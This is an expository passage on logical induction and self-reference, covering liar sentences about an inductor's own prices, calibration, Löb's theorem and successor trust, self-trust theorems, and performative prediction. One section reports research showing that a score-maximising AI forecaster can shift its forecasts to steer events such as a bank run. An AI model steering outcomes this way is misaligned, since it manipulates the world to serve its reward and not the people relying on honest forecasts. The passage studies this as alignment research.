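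The proof uses a trader that decides how much of ψ_n to buy based on the price of φ_n. If the price of φ_n is 0.65, then ψ_n is a theorem, because a long enough calculation of the day's prices proves it. The trader would therefore exploit the inductor if the price of ψ_n stayed low. The trader's purchases must vary continuously with prices, so it has to reduce them gradually to zero as the price of φ_n approaches 0.6 or 0.7, which creates the margin.

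This is good evidence for the learning claim. The inductor learns its own prices the same way it learns any other efficiently computable sequence of theorems. The proof requires only that a program computes the prices and that traders can read them.

### Why the price of "my price today is below 0.8" tends to 0.8

For each day n, Gödel's diagonal lemma gives a sentence χ_n that the axioms prove equivalent to "the price of χ_n on day n is below 0.8". This is a liar sentence about probability, and an abrupt trader would always win on sentences of this kind. The paradox resistance theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues shows that the price of χ_n on day n tends to 0.8 as n grows. The same holds for any rational threshold strictly between 0 and 1. Their slides use "at most" instead of "below", which gives the same limit.

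To see why, suppose the price is below 0.79 infinitely often. On each of those days χ_n is true, so a share that costs less than 79 cents will be worth $1. A trader can start buying when the price falls below 0.8 and increase its purchase to a full share at 0.79. Like the trader in the proof about sequences of theorems, it buys again only after the last sentence it bought has been settled. It gains at least 21 cents on each full share, so it exploits the inductor. If instead the price is above 0.81 infinitely often, χ_n is false on those days, and a trader that sells a share gains at least 81 cents. No trader can exploit a logical inductor, so from some day on the price stays between 0.79 and 0.81. The same argument works for every positive margin, so the price tends to 0.8.

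The margin can also shrink each day if a trader can write it down efficiently. The same argument with 2^−n in place of 0.01 shows that, from some day on, the price of χ_n is within 2^−n of 0.8. If this holds on day 100, the price of χ_100 agrees with 0.8 to about 30 decimal places, and the truth of χ_100 depends on the digits after that.

The price stays near 0.8, but the truth value of χ_n is always 0 or 1, so the price misses by about 0.2 when the sentence is true and by about 0.8 when it is false. The price can be accurate only as an estimate of how often the sentences are true. If it were always slightly below 0.8, every χ_n would be true and buyers would profit without limit. If it were always 0.8 or slightly above, every χ_n would be false and sellers would profit without limit. The price therefore has to be below 0.8 for some sentences and at or above 0.8 for others. By the unbiasedness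 theorem, the fraction of true sentences comes arbitrarily close to 0.8 infinitely often.

The feedback theorem gives a stronger result for days that are spaced far enough apart. After day n, a program can determine whether χ_n is true by calculating that day's price. If the program can finish this calculation for each chosen day before the next one arrives, the fraction of χ_n that are true on the chosen days converges to 0.8.

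Anyone who calculates the prices exactly can still divide the days into those with a price below 0.8 and the rest. All the sentences in the first group are true and all those in the second are false, so the inductor is badly miscalibrated by this test. It is calibrated only by tests that vary continuously with the price. On day n, such a test may go from including the day to excluding it over a price range as narrow as 2^−n, but the price is even closer to 0.8 than that.

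Under such a test, χ_n behaves like the toss of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. Reflective oracles give a similar result, since a contrarian machine with threshold 0.8 outputs 1 with probability 0.8. That probability comes from the oracle's random answers. A logical inductor can be deterministic, in which case the apparent randomness comes from the late digits of its own price.

### A single sentence about oneself

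The theorems describe long-run behavior along a sequence, so they guarantee nothing about the price of χ_100 on day 100. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that an inductor remains an inductor if we change its prices on finitely many days. We could therefore set the price of χ_100 on day 100 to 0.1, which would make the sentence true and the price badly wrong. After day 100 the sentence is no longer paradoxical, because a program can calculate that the price that day was 0.1, and the price of χ_100 then tends to 1.

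A single sentence about a digit of π gets no better guarantee than one about the inductor's own beliefs. In both cases the inductor has to learn a pattern from earlier sentences, and the theorems do not bound how many days this takes. The weakness therefore comes from learning in general rather than from self-reference, as the reduction would predict. In practice, though, it matters more for self-reference if a reasoner faces one important question about itself that is unlike any it has met before.

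### A sentence about another inductor's price

A second logical inductor can correctly predict sentences about the first inductor's prices that the first cannot. Let P be a logical inductor, and let φ_n now be its liar sentence with threshold 1/2, so that φ_n is true exactly when P's price for it on day n is below 1/2. P's price for φ_n tends to 1/2. Let another inductor, P′, price the same sentences. Since φ_n does not mention P′, its truth does not depend on what P′ predicts. We can build P′ with the usual algorithm but include traders with enough time to compute P's prices. These traders can compute whether φ_n is true, so the price in P′ approaches 1 for true sentences and 0 for false ones.

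*The set of logical inductors is not convex* uses a pair of this kind to show that the average of two logical inductors need not be a logical inductor. If φ_n is true, the average of the two prices is about (1/2 + 1)/2 = 3/4. If φ_n is false, it is about (1/2 + 0)/2 = 1/4. A trader can therefore tell from the average alone which sentences are true. It buys at 3/4, sells at 1/4, and gains about 25 cents a share. It exploits the average by waiting until each sentence is settled and then repeating the trade. This strategy fails against P because an efficient trader cannot tell from P's price whether φ_n is true.

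A comment under *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* raises the question of whether the average of two logical inductors would be a logical inductor if each one's traders could see the other's prices. The counterexample would then fail. A trader in P could buy φ_n for about 50 cents whenever its price in P′ was close to 1, and sell it whenever that price was close to 0. This would exploit P, so P's price could not stay near 1/2 while the price in P′ was close to the truth value of φ_n. That does not prove that such averages are always logical inductors.

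The example also shows how predicting oneself differs from predicting the digits of π. Given more time, a reasoner can calculate a digit before it has to announce a price, but extra time does not help P with its own liar sentences, because φ_n depends on the price P finally announces. A faster inductor could compute the truth values of P's liar sentences, but it would have liar sentences of its own. P's probabilities for its liar sentences become as reliable as those for other unpredictable sentences, but self-reference limits their accuracy however much computing power P has.

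### Forecasting against an adversary

Statisticians studied the same problem decades earlier, without any sentences about probabilities. In 1982 Dawid discussed a Bayesian forecaster who gives the probability of rain each day after seeing the previous days' weather. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that no prior can make such a forecaster calibrated for every possible sequence of weather. In the standard proof, which Vovk and colleagues attribute to Dawid, it rains exactly when the forecast is below 0.5. The weather therefore depends on the forecast in the same way that the truth of the liar sentence with threshold 1/2 depends on the probability assigned to it.

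Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can stay approximately calibrated by randomising. Suppose she tosses a coin each day to choose between forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51, and nature must choose the weather before the toss. Nature can no longer make it rain only on the days when she announces 0.49. If it rains on half of all days, it rains on about half of the days with each forecast, so both forecasts are off by only about 0.01. If it rains more often, she switches to higher numbers.

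This method works only if the result of the toss stays secret. A reasoner that predicts itself cannot keep it secret, because a sentence about its price refers to the price it announces after any coin toss. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) explains more generally that classic calibration can fail when people act on the forecast, but a continuous version still holds. A contrarian oracle machine sees the outcome of the oracle's coin toss but cannot tell the exact probability, which is the opposite of nature's position in Foster and Vohra's result.

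Kakade and Foster introduced a continuous version, called weak calibration, in 2004. As *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) explains, a test multiplies each day's error a_t − c_t, where a_t is the outcome and c_t is the forecast, by a weight w(c_t), then averages the results over all T days. Ordinary calibration allows weights that jump between 0 and 1, such as "1 if the forecast is below 0.5", but weak calibration allows only weights with a limited slope. Kakade and Foster proved that a forecaster can pass all the weak calibration tests without randomising, so the result holds even if nature sees each forecast before acting.

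*Approachability, Regret and Calibration* (2013) credits Vovk and colleagues with an independent proof, and describes how a little randomness turns weak calibration back into approximate ordinary calibration. In the simplest case, the forecaster rounds at random to a nearby point on a grid. If her calculated forecast is 0.497, she announces 0.50 with probability 0.7 and 0.49 with probability 0.3. The outcome may depend on the calculated forecast, but not on which way it is rounded.

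Vovk and colleagues' main theorem on defensive forecasting has a short proof. Each day a sceptic announces a continuous function S(p), which gives the size of her bet on rain if the forecast is p. The forecaster then announces p, nature chooses the outcome y, which is 1 for rain and 0 for no rain, and the sceptic gains S(p) × (y − p). The forecaster can always prevent a gain. If S is zero for some p, the forecaster announces that p. Otherwise S, being continuous, is always positive or always negative, and the forecaster announces 1 or 0 respectively. As with MarketMaker's prices, the sceptic then cannot profit. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* extends the theorem to forecasts of many quantities at once.

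In a logical inductor, the fixed-point search acts as the forecaster and the combined traders act as the sceptic. The sceptic can also be a simple record of past errors. In one of Vovk and colleagues' algorithms, S(p) is the sum of all past errors y_i − p_i, with more weight for forecasts p_i that were close to p. The forecaster looks for a p at which these weighted errors cancel. Suppose each error has weight exp(−(p − p_i)²/0.04), the first forecast is 0.5, and nature follows Dawid's rule. It does not rain on the first day, so the only error is negative and the second forecast is 0. Then it rains. The next three forecasts are about 0.28, 0.42 and 0.56, followed by about 0.46 and 0.53. The forecasts move towards 0.5 even though the forecaster does not know that nature is reacting to her.

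Vovk and colleagues' theorem makes no assumption about how nature behaves, so they prove no separate result for contrarian data. With narrower weights, they ran the same algorithm on 1,000 random bits, and its forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of a standard rule based on the frequency of 1s so far. When they added 1,000 zeros, the forecasts fell fairly quickly. The algorithm needed only ten steps of repeated halving to find each forecast.

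If nature reacts continuously, a forecaster can do better than match a frequency. In the sliding reaction from the first section, an event has probability 3 − 5p for forecasts p between 0.4 and 0.6. If she often made forecasts close to 0.45, the event would happen about 75% of those times, and a continuous test would detect the error. A continuously calibrated forecaster must therefore spend nearly all her time close to the fixed point, 1/2. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* applies this reasoning to games. All the players see the same forecast of how everyone will play, and each chooses a nearly best reply that varies continuously with it. A calibrated forecast must usually be close to the play it causes, so the players are nearly in a Nash equilibrium most of the time. This partly answers Demski and Garrabrant's objection to equilibrium theory, although the players must all rely on the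 same forecaster.

This older work strengthens the learning claim in one important respect. Its forecasters have no model of themselves or of how the world reacts to them, and they use the same rule for rain, random bits and adversaries. They become calibrated by keeping track of their errors. The results also don't depend on the details of logical induction, such as its theorem prover and its list of traders.

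These results do not remove the need for a fixed-point search, which appears again in Kakade and Foster's deterministic method. The search is trivial for a single probability, as the ten halving steps show, but *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard* (2012) gives evidence that it becomes difficult when there are many possible outcomes. Both lines of work also require continuous tests. They therefore support the view that a general learner can handle self-reference if it has a fixed-point search.

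Calibration is also a modest achievement because, as Vovk and colleagues point out, a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated while ignoring useful information. If rainy and dry days alternate, for example, someone who always forecasts a 50% chance of rain is calibrated but has missed the pattern. A logical inductor would learn the pattern, because a trader could profit from prices that ignored it. It can also learn even if the answers arrive very late, whereas the forecasters in this older work find out each day whether they were right.

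## Trust in one's future beliefs, and its limits

Someone who puts off a decision until next week expects next week's judgement to be at least as good as today's. Löb's theorem prevents a reasoner that accepts only what it can prove from having this kind of trust in general. A logical inductor has a form of this trust, because its prices come to match what it expects its later prices to be.

### Löb's theorem

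Let T be a consistent formal theory that can prove basic facts about its own proofs, such as Peano arithmetic. The statement "if T proves φ, then φ" means that T's proofs of the sentence φ can be trusted. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T proves this statement only when it already proves φ. If φ is "0 = 1", the statement is equivalent to the consistency of T. Since T is consistent, it does not prove 0 = 1, so it cannot prove its own consistency. T therefore cannot prove the statement for every φ, even if all its proofs are correct.

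The proof uses the diagonal lemma. Suppose T endorses its proofs of φ. The lemma supplies a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ". T can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose T proves L. Then T also proves "if T proves L, then φ", because the two are equivalent.
2. A program can check any proof, so if T proves L, T also proves that it proves L. Combined with step 1, this means that T proves φ.
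3. T endorses its proofs of φ, so φ is true.

These steps show that if T proves L, then φ holds. This is the sentence L, so T has proved L. T can also prove that it has proved L, so T proves φ.

The theorem causes trouble when a reasoner hands its work to a successor. *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) considers a program that accepts provably safe successors but fails to prove itself safe. Call a program safe if it never releases a certain poison and only accepts safe successors. Let X be a program that never releases the poison and accepts any successor that T proves safe, and let Y be a program that plainly releases it. If T proved that X is safe, it would also prove that X never accepts Y, and hence that T never proves Y safe. Since an inconsistent theory proves everything, T would have proved its own consistency, which Löb's theorem rules out.

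X could accept a successor that relies on a weaker theory, because T can prove some weaker theories consistent. But that successor could accept only a successor with a still weaker theory, and so on. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* uses the term "Löbian obstacle" for an agent's inability to trust a successor that relies on the same theory.

### Probabilities that describe themselves

In 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz proposed probabilistic reflection, which replaces proofs with probabilities. It requires a reasoner's probabilities P to describe themselves, so that whenever a < P(φ) < b, P gives probability 1 to the sentence "a < P(φ) < b". They proved that coherent probabilities of this kind exist, using a fixed-point theorem of the same type as the one behind reflective oracles.

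The strict inequalities prevent a contradiction. Let G be equivalent to "P(G) is below 0.5". If P(G) were below 0.5, P would assign probability 1 to that statement, and so to G. If P(G) were above 0.5, P would assign probability 1 to that, and so probability 0 to G. So P(G) must be exactly 0.5. P then assigns probability 1 to P(G) lying between 0.499 and 0.501, or between any tighter bounds on either side of 0.5, but only probability 0.5 to P(G) being below 0.5.

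Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) note in *Understanding Trust* that this system is not computationally feasible. A logical inductor's beliefs about its own current prices are a computable counterpart, accurate to within a margin of error that shrinks over time. Demski and colleagues also credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning.

We can see why by giving a logical inductor its own version of Löb's sentence L: "If today's price of this sentence is above 0.9, then 0 = 1." Since 0 = 1 is false, this sentence is true exactly when its price is at most 0.9, which makes it a liar sentence. The price of such sentences tends to 0.9 without raising the price of "0 = 1". Step 2 of Löb's proof has no counterpart here, because an inductor that prices a sentence barely above 0.9 need not put a high price on the claim that the price is above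 0.9. By contrast, whenever T proves a sentence, it can also prove that it has done so.

### Expecting what one will later expect

In ordinary probability theory, a detective who is certain that tomorrow's evidence will convince her of a suspect's guilt must already be convinced today. If she thinks the evidence might go either way, her probability of guilt today is the average of the probabilities she might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a similar result for a logical inductor, which revises its probabilities by calculating as well as by receiving new theorems.

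The result uses the inductor's expectation of a quantity X between 0 and 1, which on day n is the average price of the n sentences "X is above 0", "X is above 1/n", and so on up to "X is above (n−1)/n". If the four prices on day 4 are 1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the expectation is 0.65. This average always lies between 0 and 1, even if the inductor has not yet learned that X can only have one value.

Let f(n) be a later day, such as day 2n or day 2^n, and let φ_1, φ_2, … be an efficiently computable sequence of sentences. The "no expected net update" theorem states that the difference between the price of φ_n on day n and the inductor's expectation, on day n, of its price on day f(n) tends to zero. For example, if the inductor thinks the later price is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3, today's price should be about 0.6.

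A trader could profit if the inductor's current prices kept differing from the later prices it expects. Suppose φ_n costs 50 cents today, but the inductor expects a later price of 60 cents. The trader buys a share of φ_n and sells a bundle of 1/n of a share in each of the n sentences about the later price, which brings in 60 cents. On day f(n) it sells its share of φ_n at that day's price, q. The bundle it sold will cost it about q dollars once the prover has settled those sentences. These two amounts nearly cancel, leaving a profit of about 10 cents whatever q is. A trader that could do this infinitely often would exploit the inductor. The trader has to recognise day f(n) when it comes, so the theorem requires f(n) to be computable in time polynomial in f(n).

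This trader can profit whether or not φ_n is true, because it can resell its share to the inductor. The theorem therefore establishes that present prices agree with expected later prices, while other results cover the accuracy of those prices. But Garrabrant and colleagues also say that a good reasoner should expect its beliefs about a hard problem to become more accurate. A more general version of the theorem implies that the inductor expects this. It states that the inductor's expected value for w shares of φ_n equals its expected value for w times the later price of φ_n, up to a vanishing error, where w is any weight between 0 and 1 that depends continuously on prices up to the later day.

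If w is the later price itself, the inductor expects its squared error to fall by the variance of that price. In the example with later prices of 0.9 and 0.3, today's price of 0.6 has an expected squared error of 0.24. The later prices have expected squared errors of 0.09 and 0.21, which average 0.15. The reduction of 0.09 is the square of 0.3, the amount by which the price will move.

### Self-trust and the liar's later price

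The self-trust theorem is roughly that if the inductor learned its price for φ_n on a later day f(n) would be above 0.95, it would immediately give φ_n a probability of at least about 0.95, even if φ_n had seemed unlikely until then.

The exact statement replaces "given that" with a weight. For a threshold p and a margin δ, let w be 0 if the later price is at most p, 1 if it is at least p + δ, and in between let w rise in a straight line. With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, a later price of 0.955 has a weight of 0.5. Let t be 1 if φ_n is true and 0 if it is false. The theorem states that

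E_n(t × w) ≥ p × E_n(w),

up to an error that tends to zero, where E_n is the inductor's expectation on day n. Dividing both sides by E_n(w) gives the rough version.

The division is informative only if E_n(w) is large compared with the error. Suppose the inductor expects w to be 0.001 and the error on that day is also 0.001. The theorem then allows any value for the left side, so it does not determine what the inductor would believe if it learned of such an unlikely change of mind.

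Garrabrant and colleagues explain the gradual weight with a liar sentence about a later price. Let φ_n state that its own price on day f(n) will be below 0.5. On day f(n), the price will be extremely close to 0.5. Conditional on the later price being exactly 0.5, the inductor on day n assigns φ_n almost no probability, because a price of 0.5 makes the sentence false. Conditional only on the later price being extremely close to 0.5, it assigns φ_n a probability of roughly 0.5, because it can't predict on which side of 0.5 the price will fall.

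An abrupt weight would make the theorem false in this case. Let w be 1 if the later price is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and suppose the inductor thinks the two cases are equally likely, with the price very close to 0.5 in both. Then φ_n is false whenever w is 1, so the left side of the inequality is 0, while the right side is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With a gradual weight and δ = 0.01, a later price of 0.500001 gets a weight of only 0.0001, so both sides are close to 0. If we lower the threshold to 0.49, every price near 0.5 gets full or nearly full weight. The left side is then about 0.5 and the right side about 0.49, as the theorem requires.

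The inductor is right not to defer to a later price of exactly 0.5, because that price implies the sentence is false. It could infer the same about another forecaster's liar sentence if it learned that forecaster's exact probability. The exception therefore applies to any forecast that affects the event it predicts, whoever makes it.

### Beliefs about the consistency of the axioms

A logical inductor that works from Peano arithmetic also assigns prices to statements about whether those axioms are consistent. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "no proof of a contradiction has f(n) or fewer symbols" tends to 1. Peano arithmetic proves each of these sentences, because a program can check every text of that length, so this is a case of the earlier result about sequences of theorems.

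Suppose the program X only considers proofs of at most a million symbols. T can then prove that X never accepts Y by checking every text up to that length, although this proof would be far longer than a million symbols. A logical inductor can become confident of such facts without the long proof. Löb's theorem only prevents T from endorsing all its proofs at once, and a reasoner that has to act by a deadline will only use proofs of limited length.

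The inductor learns to trust other consistent theories in the same way, including stronger ones such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that these results are unimpressive on their own, since a program could simply assume that every theory is consistent until it finds a contradiction. But such a program would trust an inconsistent theory until it found the contradiction, which could take a very long time. If an efficiently computable list contains only inconsistent theories, a logical inductor's price on day n for "the nth theory is inconsistent" tends to 1, even if the shortest contradictions are extremely long.

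The axioms neither prove nor refute the general statement "Peano arithmetic is consistent", so its price converges to a number strictly between 0 and 1. Some worlds in which the statement is false remain plausible forever. In these worlds, the proof of a contradiction has a "non-standard" length, greater than every ordinary whole number. The prover can rule out each ordinary length but never a non-standard one.

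This doubt is useful when the axioms change. Conditioning a logical inductor's prices on the consistency of Peano arithmetic produces a logical inductor for the stronger theory that includes that statement as an axiom. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this for any sentence compatible with the original axioms.

### Trusting the limit of one's beliefs

A logical inductor's price for each sentence converges to a limit over time. The self-trust theorems don't establish that its price today matches its expectation of that limit. They concern prices on definite later days, which a program can compute, whereas the limit may not be computable. Garrabrant (2016), in *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, asked whether there is a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic for which this match holds and the axioms prove that the limits exist.

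One simple attempt, which fails, is to add a rule that sets all prices to 0 forever if the prover ever finds a contradiction. The rule never takes effect, but it lets us prove from the axioms of Peano arithmetic that every price has a limit. If the axioms are consistent, the usual proof applies, and if they are not, the limit is 0. The price of "1 + 1 = 2" tends to 1. But the inductor believes that the limit of this price is 1 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 otherwise, so its expectation of the limit tends to its limiting probability that Peano arithmetic is consistent. If that probability is 0.7, for example, the inductor becomes nearly certain that 1 + 1 = 2 while expecting its final probability for the sentence to be about 0.7.

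A commenter under Garrabrant's post proposed that the prover should instead switch to an arbitrary consistent theory if it finds a contradiction. The axioms could then prove that the prices always form a logical inductor over some theory. The commenter later marked a key step as false. In a second comment, the same person argued that this doubt does not affect specific later days, because assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent would barely change the inductor's expectation of its price on day f(n).

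Peano arithmetic can prove that any finite part of its own axioms is consistent. An inductor over Peano arithmetic could therefore learn that another inductor, using only a suitable finite part of those axioms, will end up certain of "1 + 1 = 2". It cannot get the same assurance about itself, because its axioms do not prove their own consistency. Probabilities therefore do not remove all of the Löbian obstacle. The remaining doubt has little practical effect, though, because a reasoner has to act on the beliefs it has on a particular day.

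### Altered selves and other reasoners

The self-trust theorems concern the price that the inductor's original program computes for day f(n), which is a mathematical fact. They do not guarantee that a particular machine will still be running that program on day f(n), because after day n someone might edit the program or a fault might corrupt its memory. The inductor would have to estimate that risk from evidence, as people do when they decide not to rely on the opinions they will have when drunk.

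Philosophers have studied the same kind of deference without assuming that the trusted source is oneself. In *Evidence*, Kevin Dorst argues that strict "Reflection" principles, which require a person to adopt whatever probability the evidence supports, leave no real room for uncertainty about what it supports. He defends a weaker principle, that what the evidence supports is likely to be true, and connects it with I. J. Good's 1967 result that looking at free evidence before deciding does not make the expected outcome worse. The self-trust theorem has a similar form, since it requires a probability of at least p rather than one exactly equal to the later price.

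Trust in another reasoner is harder to establish than trust in one's later self. The trader that enforced agreement with later prices could resell its shares to the inductor. If another reasoner, Q, announces probabilities but does not trade with the inductor, a trader that follows Q has to hold its shares until the prover settles the sentences, and it profits only if Q was right. The inductor therefore has reason to follow Q's forecasts only as far as Q's record justifies. A successor with a different program also counts as another reasoner, even if its program improves on the inductor's.

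Like the results on beliefs about current prices, the self-trust theorems guarantee nothing about any single question. This matters when a reasoner chooses a successor, because it might make that choice only once and so have no earlier mistakes to learn from.

### What theories of trust between agents still lack

Demski and colleagues define trust in terms of actions. One agent trusts another, relative to a stated set of possible modifications, if it would not prefer to modify the other in any of those ways when given the chance. The two can be the same agent at different times. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them. *Seeking Collaborators*, which describes the same line of research, identifies self-trust as the bottleneck for avoiding harmful self-modification.

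Demski and colleagues prove their theorems for agents that follow updateless decision theory. Such an agent responds to each observation as its original beliefs recommend. The simplest theorem covers an agent that chooses a plan for all observations at once. The theorem assumes that only outward behaviour affects the results. Any plan that includes self-modification then has an equally good counterpart that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent makes every choice in a single calculation, so it never has to trust a decision it has not yet made.

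Their more realistic agent chooses each action separately, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, and we erase its memory of the first choice but tell it whether it is making the first or second choice. It receives $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it is 80% likely to press red the other time, red is worth $4 on average and green only $2, so it presses red. It would earn more if it could make itself press green both times.

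Demski and colleagues prove that this second agent also never strictly prefers to modify itself, under assumptions that rule out such problems and limit each modification to one later choice. The agent doesn't need to know what it will later choose, only that it will use the same decision rule. But it has to estimate the value of its later choice as accurately as if it already knew what that choice would be. They compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before finding the move. They describe all these results as sketches.

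Demski and colleagues consider logical induction a good starting point for removing this assumption, but identify several gaps. An inductor's early prices can be almost arbitrary, so an agent that always acted on its original beliefs would rely on very poor ones. It is also unclear what counts as an observation when beliefs change through calculation. They suggest using the reasoner's entire list of beliefs, but a sentence that states every price on a given day is much longer than any sentence the inductor prices that day. They describe an unpublished method by Sam Eisenstat that addresses this size problem, and conjecture that further conditions on the reasoner's beliefs would yield a better theorem.

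These gaps have different sources. Poor early beliefs are an ordinary weakness of learning. The size problem would also arise if the inductor had to describe another reasoner with an equally long list of beliefs. The two-button problem involves self-reference, because the agent's best action depends on what it predicts about its own other choice.

More recently, Demski has given less attention to perfecting decision theory. MATS's *Abram Demski*, a profile for applicants to a research mentoring programme, describes a project that uses two logical inductors to study when one should trust the other. One inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress, and the other represents progress in AI. According to another version of the profile, "fundamental unknowns" remain in how one agent can trust another, and even an agent's trust in itself is a difficult case.

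*what comes with cheap math* reports on its author's work with Anson Berns on trust between logical inductors. The two translated results from philosophical work on deference into logical induction, and used an AI system to write proofs for the proof checker Lean. The results are provisional, because the author had not yet read the Lean proofs or even the formal theorem statements, and had several times found large gaps between a claimed result and what Lean had verified. The post also lists problems that would remain even if the proofs were correct. For example, the model uses a simple decision theory that ignores updateless reasoning, and it leaves out self-fulfilling prophecies.

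## Where accurate prediction leaves the answer open: self-fulfilling beliefs and untaken actions

A student who expects to pass an exam may study hard and pass, but the same student may give up and fail if they expect to fail. Either prediction would come true, so accuracy gives the student no reason to prefer one. Self-fulfilling beliefs therefore count against the sufficiency claim, that accurate beliefs about oneself leave no further problem of self-reference. Beliefs about actions that a reasoner never takes also count against it, because nothing happens that could correct them.

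### When several predictions are accurate

Suppose a bank has three large depositors and fails if at least two of them withdraw their money. A forecaster publishes a probability p that the bank will fail, and each depositor then independently withdraws with probability p. The bank's actual chance of failure is 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or 3p² − 2p³. The forecast is accurate if this equals p, which happens when p(2p − 1)(p − 1) = 0, so p can be 0, 0.5 or 1. The forecaster would therefore be right to announce that the bank is certain to survive, certain to fail, or equally likely to do either.

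Correcting errors leads to one of these answers, and the starting point determines which. If a forecaster starts at 0.45 and always announces the frequency she has just observed, her next forecasts are about 0.43, 0.39 and 0.34, and they approach 0. If she starts at 0.55, they approach 1. A forecast of 0.5 is also accurate, but any small departure from it grows.

Logical induction has the same difficulty. For each day n, let σ_n be a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is above 0.5. As with the liar sentences, traders rule out most prices. A buyer would exploit the inductor if the price were between 0.51 and 0.99 infinitely often, and a seller would do so if it were between 0.01 and 0.49 infinitely often. The same holds for any margin, so the prices must end up close to 0, 0.5 or 1. They can stay near 0.5 only if they fall above and below it in a pattern that no efficient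 trader can exploit.

The value that the prices approach depends on which traders start with money. If most of it goes to a trader that buys σ_n at any price below 1, the price stays near 1, which makes the sentence true and the trader's bets good. If most of it goes to a seller instead, the price stays near 0, so the sentence is false and the seller's bets are good. Both markets satisfy the logical induction criterion. In the corresponding case for proof, only one outcome is possible. If a sentence H is equivalent to "the axioms prove H", then the axioms prove "if the axioms prove H, then H", and by Löb's theorem they prove H.

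The choice among reflective oracles is just as open. Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma are each programmed to cooperate with the same probability as the other. Every probability from 0 to 1 is consistent, and for each one there is an oracle under which both players cooperate with that probability. Requiring that no other oracle be better for everyone may not narrow the choice. If we add a jailer who prefers longer sentences and has no other part in the game, every outcome meets the requirement, because whatever helps the players hurts the jailer. To exclude the jailer, we would have to decide whose interests count, and accuracy doesn't settle that.

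### Rewarding forecasts that influence events

Statisticians use scoring rules to reward forecasters. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster maximizes her expected score by reporting the probability she believes. For a forecast of p, for example, the quadratic rule gives her 1 − 2(1 − p)² points if the event happens and 1 − 2p² if it does not. The theory assumes that the forecast does not affect the event. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956, and most later work has kept it.

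Forecasts that influence what they predict are called performative. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use the example of a newspaper's AI system that publishes the probability p of a bank run. The actual probability is then

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all accurate. Under the quadratic rule, the accurate forecasts of 10% and 90% both earn an expected 0.82 points, and 60% earns 0.52. The rule therefore treats a probably safe bank and a probably doomed one as equally good.

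A forecaster who maximises her expected score would choose none of the three. Her best forecast is that a run is certain, which makes its probability 94.6% and gives her an expected score of 0.892. Her best forecast at the low end is about 3%, which makes the probability of a run about 8% and gives her an expected score of about 0.844. Moving slightly away from an accurate forecast can raise her score because the penalty grows with the square of the error, while the gain from making the event more predictable grows in proportion to the move.

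Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule (one under which honesty is the only best policy when forecasts don't affect the outcome), there are cases where the only accurate forecast does not earn the highest score. They also prove that if the world's reaction to the forecast is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate unless it lies at the edge of the range. If raising the forecast by ten percentage points raises the event's probability by only one, the best-scoring forecast under the quadratic rule can still be wrong by five percentage points.

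For events with two outcomes, other scoring rules can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to accuracy as we like if forecasts have bounded influence on the outcome. But these rules must penalise some errors vastly more than others, and they still favour the highest or the lowest of the accurate forecasts. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors. Chan (*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, 2022) also found that strictly proper rules can reward experts for manipulating the world, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this within his model.

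Instead of maximising its score in this way, a learner can treat the event's current probability as given, adjust its forecast to match, and repeat with the new probability. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several such methods lead to accurate or nearly accurate forecasts under suitable conditions, including repeated gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. Prediction markets in which each trader is small do so too. They consider such learners safer than score maximisers because the learners report what they believe and do not select an outcome to serve a goal. In the bank example, a learner that repeatedly announces the last observed frequency ends at 10% if it starts below 60%, and at 90% if it starts above. Ordinary correction therefore finds an accurate forecast, which supports the learning claim, but the bank's survival depends on where the learner started,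 which counts against the sufficiency claim.

Earlier researchers mostly tried to remove an AI forecast's influence on the outcome, for example by asking what would happen if nobody read the forecast. A reasoner that acts on its own beliefs cannot do this because it always reads its own forecast.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program and the rules of the game. A person would easily choose the $10, but an agent that reasons about itself can conclude that it should take the $5.

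Suppose the agent searches for a proof that taking $5 leads to more money than taking $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let S be the statement "If the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets nothing." If the agent finds a proof of S, it takes the $5 and gets $5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The axioms therefore prove that if they prove S, then S holds. By Löb's theorem they prove S, so an agent that searches for long enough finds the proof and takes the $5.

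A common repair is the chicken rule, under which the agent immediately takes any action it can prove it will not take. An agent with consistent axioms never finds such a proof, because taking the action would make the proof's conclusion false. So the agent cannot dismiss the $10 on the grounds that it will not take the money.

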